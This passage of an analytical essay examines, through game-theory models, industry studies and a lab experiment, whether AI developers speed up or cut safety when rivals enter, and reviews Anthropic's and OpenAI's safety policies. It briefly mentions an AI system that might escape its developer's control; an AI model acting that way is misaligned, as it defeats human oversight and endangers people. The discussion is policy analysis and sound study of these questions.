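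They separated these effects by measuring two kinds of closeness. Companies are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the product market if they sell in the same industries. For example, IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all patented in similar fields, but of the four, only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. For each company, the economists then added up other companies' research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the product market.

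Companies tended to spend more on research when their product-market rivals did, as they would if research spending were a strategic complement. To separate this effect from shocks that rivals share, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. A state's credit makes research cheaper for companies that do it there, which gives them a reason to spend more that is unrelated to their rivals elsewhere. This is much closer to the data-centre fire than a simple comparison of budgets is.

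Their main conclusion was that the benefits of research that spread to other companies outweighed the business taken from competitors, so the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research. The evidence that rivals' research budgets are complements comes from an average over hundreds of companies, most of them in industries with no race for a single large prize and no risk of a shared disaster. Complements are therefore a reasonable starting guess for research budgets, but the strength of the reaction among a handful of AI developers could be quite different.

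### Intel and AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon studied Intel and AMD, which made nearly all the processors for personal computers. With so few firms there is little variation to compare, so they built a model in which both companies choose prices and research spending and customers decide when to replace their computers. They fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004 and then calculated what would have happened if AMD had not existed.

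Processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but consumers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year because Intel would have charged more. AMD's presence therefore slowed innovation slightly. In the examples based on Loury and on Lee and Wilde, by contrast, innovation speeds up when a lone firm gains its first rival.

The explanation is that processors last for years, so a monopolist that stops improving them soon runs out of customers. Intel had to compete with the chips it had already sold. Without AMD, it could also have charged more for each improvement. The patent races have no repeat customers, because they end when the winner collects a prize.

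AI companies mostly sell access by subscription or by use, so a developer without rivals would keep earning from an unchanged model as long as its customers stayed. It would have less reason than Intel to keep improving its model, and a new rival would probably spur it more. But higher prices in the absence of competition would still make each improvement more profitable, as they did for Intel.

The calculation also compares one firm with two, so it doesn't directly estimate what Intel would have done if AMD had become faster or a third processor company had appeared. Goettler and Gordon avoid the reflection problem by specifying how each company decides, so their 4.2% is only as reliable as those assumptions. The figure is small enough that a modest error in the assumptions could change its sign.

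## How far apart the competitors are

The patent races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde leave out past research, so no firm in them is ever ahead of another. AI developers have different models, chips and experience, and an incumbent may care more about how close an entrant is than about how many rivals there are.

### Effort in a close race

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies two-competitor races in which chance affects progress and each competitor responds to the other along the way. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

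A tug of war shows why. Suppose two developers compete in a series of rounds, and each one's chance of winning a round equals its share of the spending in that round, as in the Tullock contest. Whoever gets three rounds ahead wins a prize worth 10. If each developer plans ahead and expects its rival to do the same, they spend these amounts:

| Gap | Leader's spending per round | Follower's spending per round | Leader's chance of winning the round |
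|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.78 | 1.78 | 50% |
| One round | 1.22 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Two rounds | 0.06 | 0.001 | 98% |

Each developer spends according to what it stands to gain from the next round. A follower one round behind can only draw level, which is worth 1.8 because both developers then spend heavily. The leader has 8.0 at stake, the difference between being two rounds ahead and being level, so it spends more than four times as much as the follower. When the follower is two rounds behind, it almost gives up, and the leader needs to spend very little to win. Economists call the follower's loss of effort the discouragement effect.

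The tug-of-war model exaggerates how far a leader can relax, because a big enough lead wins the prize by itself. In a race to a fixed finishing line, the leader still has to reach the line. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of such a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. In such a race, an AI developer with a secure lead would keep to the pace that suited it when a distant entrant appeared.

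Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out of a race. Suppose two equally good firms need to do the same research and one starts a day earlier. If the later firm matches its rival's spending, it finishes a day late and gets nothing. If it tries to go faster, the leader can also go faster at no greater cost. The later firm expects this, so it never enters.

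### When a follower can overtake

Very few industries look like that. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the result depends on whether the firm behind can "leapfrog" the leader. If a discovery takes several steps, for instance, a follower may get lucky with the next step and move in front. That chance gives the follower a reason to stay in the race and the leader a reason to keep working hard.

A small chance of overtaking the leader can justify staying in the race if the prize is large. Suppose staying costs 10. A follower with no chance of winning should quit however large the prize is. A follower with a 2% chance should quit if the prize is worth 100, because its expected winnings are only 2, but should stay if the prize is worth 1,000, because its expected winnings are 20. People who expect AGI to be worth trillions should therefore expect developers to stay in the race after falling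 well behind.

Fudenberg and colleagues measure how far behind a firm is by the expected time until it makes the discovery. By that measure, an entrant with a mediocre model but twice as many chips as anyone else may already be level with the leader, and an incumbent with an excellent model may be far behind if it has no money to train the next one. Comparing today's models could therefore be a poor guide to which entrants worry the incumbents.

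Followers sometimes work harder than leaders. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), past research adds to a firm's chance of success, and the firm that is behind tries to catch up under some conditions. A leader with a good chance of success from past research may see less need to do more, while the follower still has a lot to gain from it.

### Escaping an entrant

These races have a fixed set of competitors, but the same ideas apply to entry. Philippe Aghion and his colleagues had earlier described an "escape-competition" effect among established rivals. When two firms are level, tougher competition lowers what each earns by staying level, so each gains more from getting ahead. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) extended this to incumbents facing a new firm with the latest technology.

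Suppose an incumbent earns 6 from its old product and could earn 10 from a better one, and an entrant may arrive with frontier technology. If the incumbent is close to the frontier, it survives the entrant's arrival only with the better product. If it is far behind, it loses its customers to the entrant with either product.

| Chance that an entrant arrives | Gain from innovating, incumbent near the frontier | Gain from innovating, incumbent far behind |
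|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 1 |

The threat of entry makes innovation more valuable to an incumbent near the frontier, which would otherwise lose everything, and less valuable to one far behind, which will probably lose its customers anyway. The example assumes that a better product always saves the near incumbent and never saves the distant one. Aghion and colleagues point out that the argument holds as long as the near incumbent is more likely to survive with a better product than the distant one is.

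### Foreign firms in British industry

Aghion and colleagues tested this on British manufacturing between 1987 and 1993, using 25,388 yearly observations of 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 industries. They measured entry by technologically advanced firms as the share of an industry's workers employed at new sites by foreign firms that had not previously operated in that industry in Britain. They measured an industry's distance from the frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

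Foreign firms may avoid industries where the incumbents are improving quickly, so simply comparing industries with more and less entry could hide its effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that made entry easier in some industries than in others, including the European Single Market Programme, privatisations under the Thatcher government and interventions after British competition inquiries.

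They calculated what would happen if the entry rate rose by half a percentage point, which is a typical difference between observations in their data:

| Industry's position | Change in incumbents' yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| Close to the frontier (10th percentile of distance) | +2 percentage points |
| Median distance | +0.7 |
| Far from the frontier (90th percentile) | −0.6 |

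Incumbents' output per worker grew by only about 1% a year on average, so a 2-point increase is large. The estimated coefficients imply that the effect of entry turned negative only in industries about 40% or more behind their American counterparts.

Aghion and colleagues also counted the American patents granted to 174 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, to check whether incumbents had become more productive by doing more research or only by copying the entrants. Entry increased patenting in industries near the frontier and reduced it in industries far behind, as it did with productivity. Copying would also tend to help lagging industries most, since they have the most to learn, but the productivity gains came in industries near the frontier.

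New British-owned firms had no measurable effect on the incumbents' productivity growth or patents. Aghion and colleagues say this fits their theory, because most of these entrants started behind the frontier. If an entrant is one step behind, incumbents near the frontier should barely react, those at an intermediate distance should innovate more, and those far behind should be discouraged. No incumbent should react to an entrant two or more steps behind. But the new British plants were also about a tenth the size of the new foreign ones, so incumbents may have ignored them because they were small.

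The results for industries near the frontier are the most relevant to frontier AI developers. They suggest that incumbents speed up when an advanced rival enters. But the British firms were trying to avoid losing their ordinary business, and many may have had inefficient factories that were easy to improve, which would have given them more room to respond than an AI developer that is already racing hard. The study also covers productivity and patents but not precautions, because few British manufacturers risked a disaster that would hurt the whole industry.

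### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied computer disk drive makers, an industry where it is unusually easy to see whether firms are racing. He found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. This held after he controlled for technological opportunities, limits on financing, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers and where there were many entrants, conditions in which firms probably paid less attention to any one rival.

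Lerner's result fits Reinganum's argument that the replacement effect weakens a leader's incentive to innovate. Mitsuru Igami found more evidence of this effect in the disk drive industry between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to move first, yet they were slower to innovate. Igami estimated that incumbents' fear of taking sales from their own existing products explained at least 51% of the difference in timing.

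Lerner found that trailing firms innovated more than leaders, while Aghion and colleagues found that lagging incumbents in Britain innovated less when foreign firms entered. The findings differ partly because Lerner compared firms with each other, and Aghion and colleagues measured how each incumbent changed when entry increased. A trailing firm could innovate more than the leader and still innovate less than before when a strong entrant arrived.

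A disk-drive maker that was behind could realistically take the lead with its next product, whereas a British firm 50% less productive than its American counterparts had little hope of matching a new American-owned factory with one innovation. The two findings are therefore compatible if firms slightly behind try harder and firms far behind give up.

AI looks more like disk drives in this respect, since each new model gives a developer another chance to take the lead. But Lerner's result may partly reflect timing. The leader is often the firm that has just released a product, so its next one is probably some time away, while its rivals' next products may be nearly ready. AI developers could produce the same pattern by releasing models on staggered, fixed schedules, even if none of them was reacting to the others.

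### When a laggard gambles on a dangerous technology

Besides giving up or working harder, a laggard can deploy a system before making it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this choice for two countries competing for a military or political advantage.

Each country's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of rising one level in each period. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and always works. Before that, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both countries. A country gets 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins and −1 if there is a disaster. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues,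 e measures enmity, or how much a competitor minds losing.

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Let a be the probability that an attempt with its current technology ends the race, either by winning or by causing a disaster, and let d be the probability of a disaster. It wins with probability a − d, which improves its payoff by e. It causes a disaster with probability d, which lowers its payoff by 1 − e. The expected change is

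(a − d)e − d(1 − e) = ae − d

The laggard therefore gambles if ae is greater than d. This is more likely if it hates losing, if its technology has a good chance of working, or if the danger is small.

If the laggard catches up, both countries are at level 2. Each can then deploy a system as powerful as the laggard's old one, but with a lower probability of disaster, d′. Each has an even chance of winning if it waits, so waiting is worth −e/2. By the same calculation, deploying is better if ae is greater than 2d′, which matches the threshold Stafford and colleagues derive for level competitors. Their threshold for the laggard is more complicated because a laggard that waits might still catch up.

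With a = 40%, d = 10% and d′ = 1%, the simplified conditions give:

| Enmity, e | What a laggard does | What level competitors do | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Waits | Wait | Neither |
| 0.1 | Waits | Deploy the better-understood version | Level |
| 0.5 | Gambles | Deploy the better-understood version | One behind |

When enmity is moderate, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one, because the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up. When enmity is high, the laggard deploys a system it poorly understands, so the danger falls if it catches up. A laggard with very weak technology waits even if enmity is fairly high. For example, if a were only 12%, it would deploy only if enmity (e) were above 0.83.

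The leader may also take more risk when its rival is desperate, because winning quickly prevents that rival from causing a disaster. Tan's "saviour premium" gives a similar reason to deploy early. Stafford and colleagues get broadly the same results with more than two competitors. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement if enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak, but a three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the laggards' technology is strong.

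Companies probably mind losing a race less than rival countries do, since a company that loses can sell something else. But a developer that considers its rival reckless minds losing a lot, so a safety-motivated developer that falls slightly behind could have a strong reason to cut corners.

Competitors in this model can't choose how fast to do research, because their knowledge grows at a fixed rate without any investment. The model therefore covers only the decision to deploy. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a race could end with the laggard giving up, effort and corner-cutting would both be highest when the laggard was close to giving up.

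### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an AI race by recruiting participants online and pairing them, with each person playing a company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

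Unsafe choices also created a risk of a "setback", which wiped out the player's earnings from the game. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

These rules strongly reward a narrow lead. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, its average length, and the maximum risk is 60%. Two players who always choose safe each earn 59. If one of them switches to unsafe in one round, that player wins the whole prize by half a step, faces a 6.7% risk of a setback, and earns about 103 on average.

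Participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time after the first round. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The strongest other pattern was that participants tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. For a participant who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing it, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round was associated with a chance of about 65% to 70%, depending on the statistical model.

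The effect of falling behind is much less certain, despite the paper's title. In one model, when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the model that left out each participant's first choice. After choosing unsafe, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. In simpler models, which gave position the same effect in every situation, being ahead was also associated with more unsafe choices.

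The rules also gave laggards unusually little to lose from unsafe choices. A participant who expected to lose could choose unsafe with no risk of a setback and earn more in every round, whereas a company that releases a dangerous AI system faces the consequences even if it is in second place. Under these rules, a larger effect of falling behind would not have been surprising, so the weak effect observed is evidence against strong desperation among laggards, at least when the stakes are small.

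The finding that people match a rival's unsafe choices is more likely to apply to companies, since it was stronger and held across the main models. But the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about nine rounds. They could see exactly what their opponent chose, and a setback harmed only the player who caused it. Companies have boards, employees and regulators, and often can't see what precautions their rivals take. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their results are associations and don't isolate how one player's choice affects the other's.

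### Entrants at different distances

In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by a fixed amount, so these distances can be expressed in months. The table uses Gan's inputs and assumes that two incumbents are level when a third developer enters. It shows the value to an incumbent of getting one month further ahead, as a percentage of its expected payoff. It leaves out any effect of entry on how developers account for the danger.

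| Entrant's position | Value of a month's head start to an incumbent |
|---|---|
| No entrant | 2.25% |
| Two years behind | 2.34% |
| One year behind | 2.43% |
| Level | 2.50% |
| One year ahead | 2.34% |
| Two years ahead | 1.78% |

As in the multistage races, incumbents have the most reason to hurry when the entrant is level with them. But distance matters far less here than in the tug of war. An entrant a year behind still has a 17% chance of winning the prize, and it raises the value of a head start by almost three-quarters as much as a level entrant does. If the prize were ten times the value each developer keeps anyway, instead of three times, incumbents would have the most reason to hurry when the entrant was about 11 months ahead.

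An entrant near the frontier should get the strongest response, mostly from the incumbents closest to it. The British evidence and the work on multistage races both support this. The entrant's effect would be smaller if the incumbents were already level with one another, because each would already have a close rival to escape.

An entrant a year behind should have little effect on the leaders unless it looks able to overtake them. The leaders would have more reason to worry if the entrant was buying more chips than they were or closing the gap with each model. Weaker incumbents might react sooner, because the entrant would pass them first. The entrant might also be tempted to cut corners on safety, particularly if it thought a win by the leaders would be catastrophic.

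If an entrant overtakes the incumbents, those left a few months behind would probably speed up, as the disk-drive firms Lerner studied did, because their next model could put them back in the lead and their existing products would already be losing customers. They might also test that model less before releasing it if they cared greatly about losing. Incumbents left several years behind, with no prospect of raising the money to catch up, would be more likely to stop developing frontier models and build products on other companies' models.

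## Whether safety effort is matched or left to others

When a careful developer arrives, the incumbents can copy its precautions, or they can leave the work to it and spend less on safety themselves. In the terms used earlier, safety efforts are strategic complements if incumbents copy and strategic substitutes if they cut back. Which response to expect depends on how one developer's safety affects the danger to all of them. The danger might depend on every developer's care, on the knowledge they have built up together, or only on the care of the one that wins the race.

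### If every developer must be safe

Suppose any one developer's system could cause a disaster that ruins them all. Let x be the probability that an incumbent's system causes no disaster, and y the same probability for its rival's system. If the two are independent, both developers survive with probability xy. Raising x by 0.1 then raises their chance of survival by 0.09 when y is 0.9, but by only 0.05 when y is 0.5. Because the cross-partial of xy is positive, safety efforts are complements.

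Suppose survival is worth 10 to an incumbent and a safety level of x costs it −ln(1 − x), so that each halving of the remaining danger costs the same. Its best level is x = 1 − 1/(10y), where y is the rival's level, or zero if this formula is negative. This gives 0.89 when the rival is at 0.9, 0.80 when the rival is at 0.5, and zero when the rival is at 0.1. Two such developers can both settle at 0.89, or both at zero, where neither gains from safety effort because the other is certain to cause a disaster.

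A third developer adds another factor to the product. Since that factor is at most 1, even a perfectly safe entrant can't give the incumbents more reason for care than they had without it:

| Entrant's chance of causing no disaster | Safety level of each incumbent |
|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Below 0.4 | 0 |

A careful entrant keeps incumbents' safety standards up if a careless company would otherwise have entered in its place, but lowers them slightly if no other company would have.

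The example assumes that safety costs money. If it takes time instead, it lowers a developer's chance of winning a prize that a disaster would also destroy, and the rival's safety no longer affects the decision. Suppose an incumbent can raise its own safety from 0.8 to 0.9, but its chance of winning then falls from 50% to 46%. If the rival's safety is y, the incumbent's expected prize rises from 0.400y to 0.414y, a gain of 3.5% whatever y is. Its reaction function is flat, so it neither raises its safety to match a careful rival nor lowers it to rely on one.

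### If developers pool safety knowledge

Some safety work produces knowledge that other developers can use, such as a test for deceptive behaviour or a better training method. Suppose developers publish all of it, and the risk of disaster is e^(−(x + y)), where x and y are now the amounts of safety research by an incumbent and its rivals. Safety efforts are then substitutes, because the incumbent's first unit of research cuts the risk by 0.63 if its rivals have done none, but by only 0.23 if they have done one unit.

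If avoiding disaster is worth 10 to each incumbent and safety research costs 1 per unit, they add research until the total reaches 2.30 units, where the risk is 10%. If an entrant contributes one unit, the incumbents cut their total from 2.30 to 1.30, and the risk stays at 10%. The incumbents can use the savings to develop AI faster. The risk falls only if the entrant supplies more than 2.30 units by itself.

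Real developers probably offset less than this. Those that do almost no safety research have little to cut, so nearly all of an entrant's work would add to the total. Applying published methods also takes skilled staff, so a company's own safety team could become more useful when others publish more.

### If only the winner's safety matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, only the winner builds an AI, so only the winner's precautions matter. Let x be a team's safety level, y its rival's, and e its enmity, or how much it minds losing. Winning is worth x to the team and losing is worth y(1 − e). A safer rival makes losing less bad, so the team has less reason to cut corners to win. With x = 0.8 and e = 0.5, winning is worth 0.55 more than losing if the rival's safety is 0.5, but only 0.35 more if it is 0.9.

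A safer rival is also a slower one in this race, which makes the team's own AI more likely to be the one that gets built. Its own carelessness is then more likely to matter. The table shows a team's best safety level against one rival when neither knows anyone's capability and capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| Rival's safety | Best reply, e = 1 | Best reply, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
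| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

When e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster no matter how safe the rival is, so the replies in that column rise only because a safer rival is slower. They rise more steeply when e = 0.8 because the team also minds losing less when the rival is safer.

Safety levels are complements here, meaning each team takes more care when the others do, but an entrant also adds competition. With e = 1, a third team that takes every precaution lowers the other two teams' safety level from 0.50 to about 0.48, compared with 0.33 if it behaves as they do. As with independent disasters, the entrant's care prevents most of the decline its arrival would otherwise cause, but it doesn't raise the incumbents' safety above its level before entry.

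Real AI development probably mixes these cases. A developer might match a rival's testing because either company's system could cause a disaster, but leave some basic safety research to the rival that publishes most.

### Races in which teams copy each other

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied whether safe or unsafe habits spread when teams can imitate one another. In each round of their race, a team plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe reduces its payoff, while playing unsafe does not and moves it s times as fast. Teams share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p. The strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. In a simulated population of 100 teams, each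 tends to adopt the strategies of those that earn more.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe teams each expect half the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they finish s times as fast and each loses everything with probability p. Their expected winnings per round are therefore s(1 − p) times those of safe teams, so both teams do better playing safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

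But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads when p is below 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all the teams would be better off playing safe, but imitation leads them to play unsafe.

Conditionally safe teams do no better than safe ones in a short race. They fall behind the unsafe team in the first round and then only keep pace with it, so the unsafe team still wins.

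More competitors make it harder for safe play to survive, because a group is then more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which wins the prize. The formula that Han and colleagues derive for larger groups gives these thresholds when s = 1.5:

| Teams in the race | Probability of disaster above which safe play wins out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

Copying works better in a long race, where teams care mostly about their earnings in each round. In Han and colleagues' example, if nobody detects unsafe play, an always-safe strategy beats an unsafe one only if p is above 0.64. A conditionally safe strategy only needs p above 0.25, because it denies the unsafe team an advantage after the first round.

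That lower figure makes copying look more effective than it is. A conditionally safe team facing an unsafe rival plays unsafe in every round after the first, but in the basic version of Han and colleagues' model, it never risks a disaster of its own. When a disaster destroys both teams' earnings, the threshold rises to 0.5. Copying still helps, and by more than it could in a short race. So the threat of matching a rival's carelessness might restrain developers that expect to compete for customers for many years, but not those that expect a decisive prize within a few generations of models.

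*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom in a similar race. Placing the teams on a grid, where each competed with only a few neighbours, made almost no difference. But unsafe play became much rarer when a few teams had many competitors and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a minority of its members. The finding is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete with one another.

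In both studies, players imitate whoever earns most, so a careful entrant can spread its habits in a "race to the top" only if it also succeeds commercially. But the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy an opponent's last unsafe choice directly, which is closer to the conditional strategy.

### Safety spending on ordinary faults

Developers also work on less dramatic faults, such as abusive replies and bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider and the firms can all pay for safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's training helps only its own product.

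Each firm adds just enough training to reach a target. If the target is 10 and the provider's training is worth 4 to the firm, the firm adds 6. If the provider raises its contribution to 7, the firm adds only 3. As in the pooled case, the total stays at 10 until the provider's contribution alone exceeds 10.

In Tsoy's model, competing firms don't react to each other's safety spending. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost a firm little relative to its profits, and under that approximation a rival's spending doesn't change what a firm gains from its own. Each firm's safety target does fall as competitors enter, because each firm sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. In an example with moderately similar products, where doubling safety training halves accidents, Tsoy's formula implies that a third firm lowers the target by about 7%.

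Tsoy also sketches a case with several providers, which is closer to a new frontier developer entering. Firms that could switch providers would pay lower fees, but the incumbents would do as much safety training as before. Entry would lower each incumbent's total profit but not the extra profit from another unit of safety, and only that extra profit affects how much safety training it does.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that safety training never delays a release or makes a product less useful. Its result is a reason to think that entry wouldn't change how much developers spend on correcting everyday faults, but it has little bearing on precautions that would slow them down in a race.

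### More safety and more speed

If incumbents do copy an entrant's safety effort, they may also speed up. Gan shows this by requiring all three developers in his model to put a larger share of their computing power into safety research and letting them choose how much to put into capability research. The last column of the table, which follows from his formulas, gives the risk if they had kept capability research at 50%:

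| Safety share | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if research had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% |

The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit in each case. Safety research makes later models less dangerous, so another month of delay reduces the danger by less, but a developer still gains as much as before from arriving a month earlier. At a safety share of 25%, the developers would probably speed up further if they had any computing power left, so the offset might be larger than the table shows.

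Gan sets the safety shares himself, so his calculation doesn't show whether developers would choose to match one another's safety effort. But his results suggest that matching would be worthwhile even if it sped up the race, since the risk still falls by more than 20 points. If a common rule also limited capability research, a safety share of 25% would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

### Safety policies after 2023

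In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out stricter safeguards for its models as they became more capable. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Of the evidence on safety policies, this comes closest to showing how incumbents respond to a careful entrant, because both companies were at the frontier before Anthropic.

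The timing is consistent with developers matching one another, but governments were also asking for such policies. A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish their own. The three developers were building similar models and worrying about similar dangers. Companies under the same pressures can act alike without following one another, which is the reflection problem again.

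Legal requirements came after companies' first safety policies, so they can't explain why those policies appeared, but they help explain why companies still have them. Anthropic notes that governments, including those of California, New York and the European Union, have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the EU's AI Act, alongside its own voluntary policy.

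Publishing a policy also takes less effort than carrying it out. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar classifiers. This would be better evidence of matching than a published policy, since classifiers use computing power and can block harmless requests. But Anthropic is describing its own influence, and the other companies had their own reason to act once their models became more capable in biology.

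### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

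The clause makes the most sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a weapon will choose the least protected model that is good enough, so once another company has released a capable model with weak safeguards, extra safeguards on OpenAI's model may stop very few attacks. This is an extreme version of the case in which every developer must be safe, because the weakest safeguards alone determine the danger.

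The argument is weaker for a system that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger, whatever the first one does. OpenAI's announcement refers to high-risk systems without separating the two kinds of danger.

The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its safety requirements in response to a less careful rival, including a new entrant, though not all the way to the rival's level. It doesn't show that OpenAI has done so, and it doesn't provide for tightening the requirements in response to a more careful rival.

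### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

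Whether Anthropic plans to adopt safeguards without its competitors depends roughly on what the safeguards cost. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation by itself. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers, but says it can't guarantee this level of safety alone. In effect, Anthropic would take the cheaper precautions whatever its competitors do, but would do more on the most expensive ones if they did more too.

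Anthropic also committed to following its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still had an appendix on these commitments. They offer to raise Anthropic's safety effort if rivals do the same, whereas OpenAI's clause allows it to reduce its effort to match rivals.

Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, disagree about how much the rewrite changed, including whether the earlier promises were meant to hold if other developers didn't slow down too. One commenter concedes that an early description of such promises doesn't explicitly mention pausing alone, but thinks it would be odd to assume an unstated exception in case rivals carried on.

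Anthropic's rewrite looks like a case of lowering safety effort to match rivals, and Kaplan's explanation that one company's restraint wouldn't help supports that reading. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do rather than to a rival that had already abandoned its safeguards.

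Anthropic had other reasons to rewrite its safety standards. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and it thought the political climate had turned against regulation. It might also eventually have needed some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strongest security standard it describes "currently not possible". A developer that can't meet its own standard has reason to rewrite it even if all its rivals are careful.

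Two developers that each promise to adopt strict safeguards if the other does could both adopt them, or both wait for the other. Similarly, the two developers in the earlier example could settle at 0.89 or at zero.

### Independent evaluators

The clearest example of a developer raising its safety effort to match a competitor's is Altman's promise in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI that Amodei had just offered them at Anthropic. Altman named the measure he was copying and responded within the same month, so shared conditions are a less plausible explanation here than for the policies of 2023 and 2024.

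The measure was also fairly easy to match. Evaluators who observe a company's work needn't delay a release, and a company that refused them after its rival had agreed might look as if it had something to hide. The exchange is therefore good evidence that rivals match visible safety measures, but weak evidence that they would match one that delayed them by months. The companies have also exchanged only promises, so it will be more informative to compare what each allows its evaluators to see and report.

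Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord later that month. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Because the companies made these promises together, in an agreement with the government, the accord doesn't show that any of them was following Anthropic. It also doesn't require them to publish the audit results.

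## What competitors can see and how responses build up

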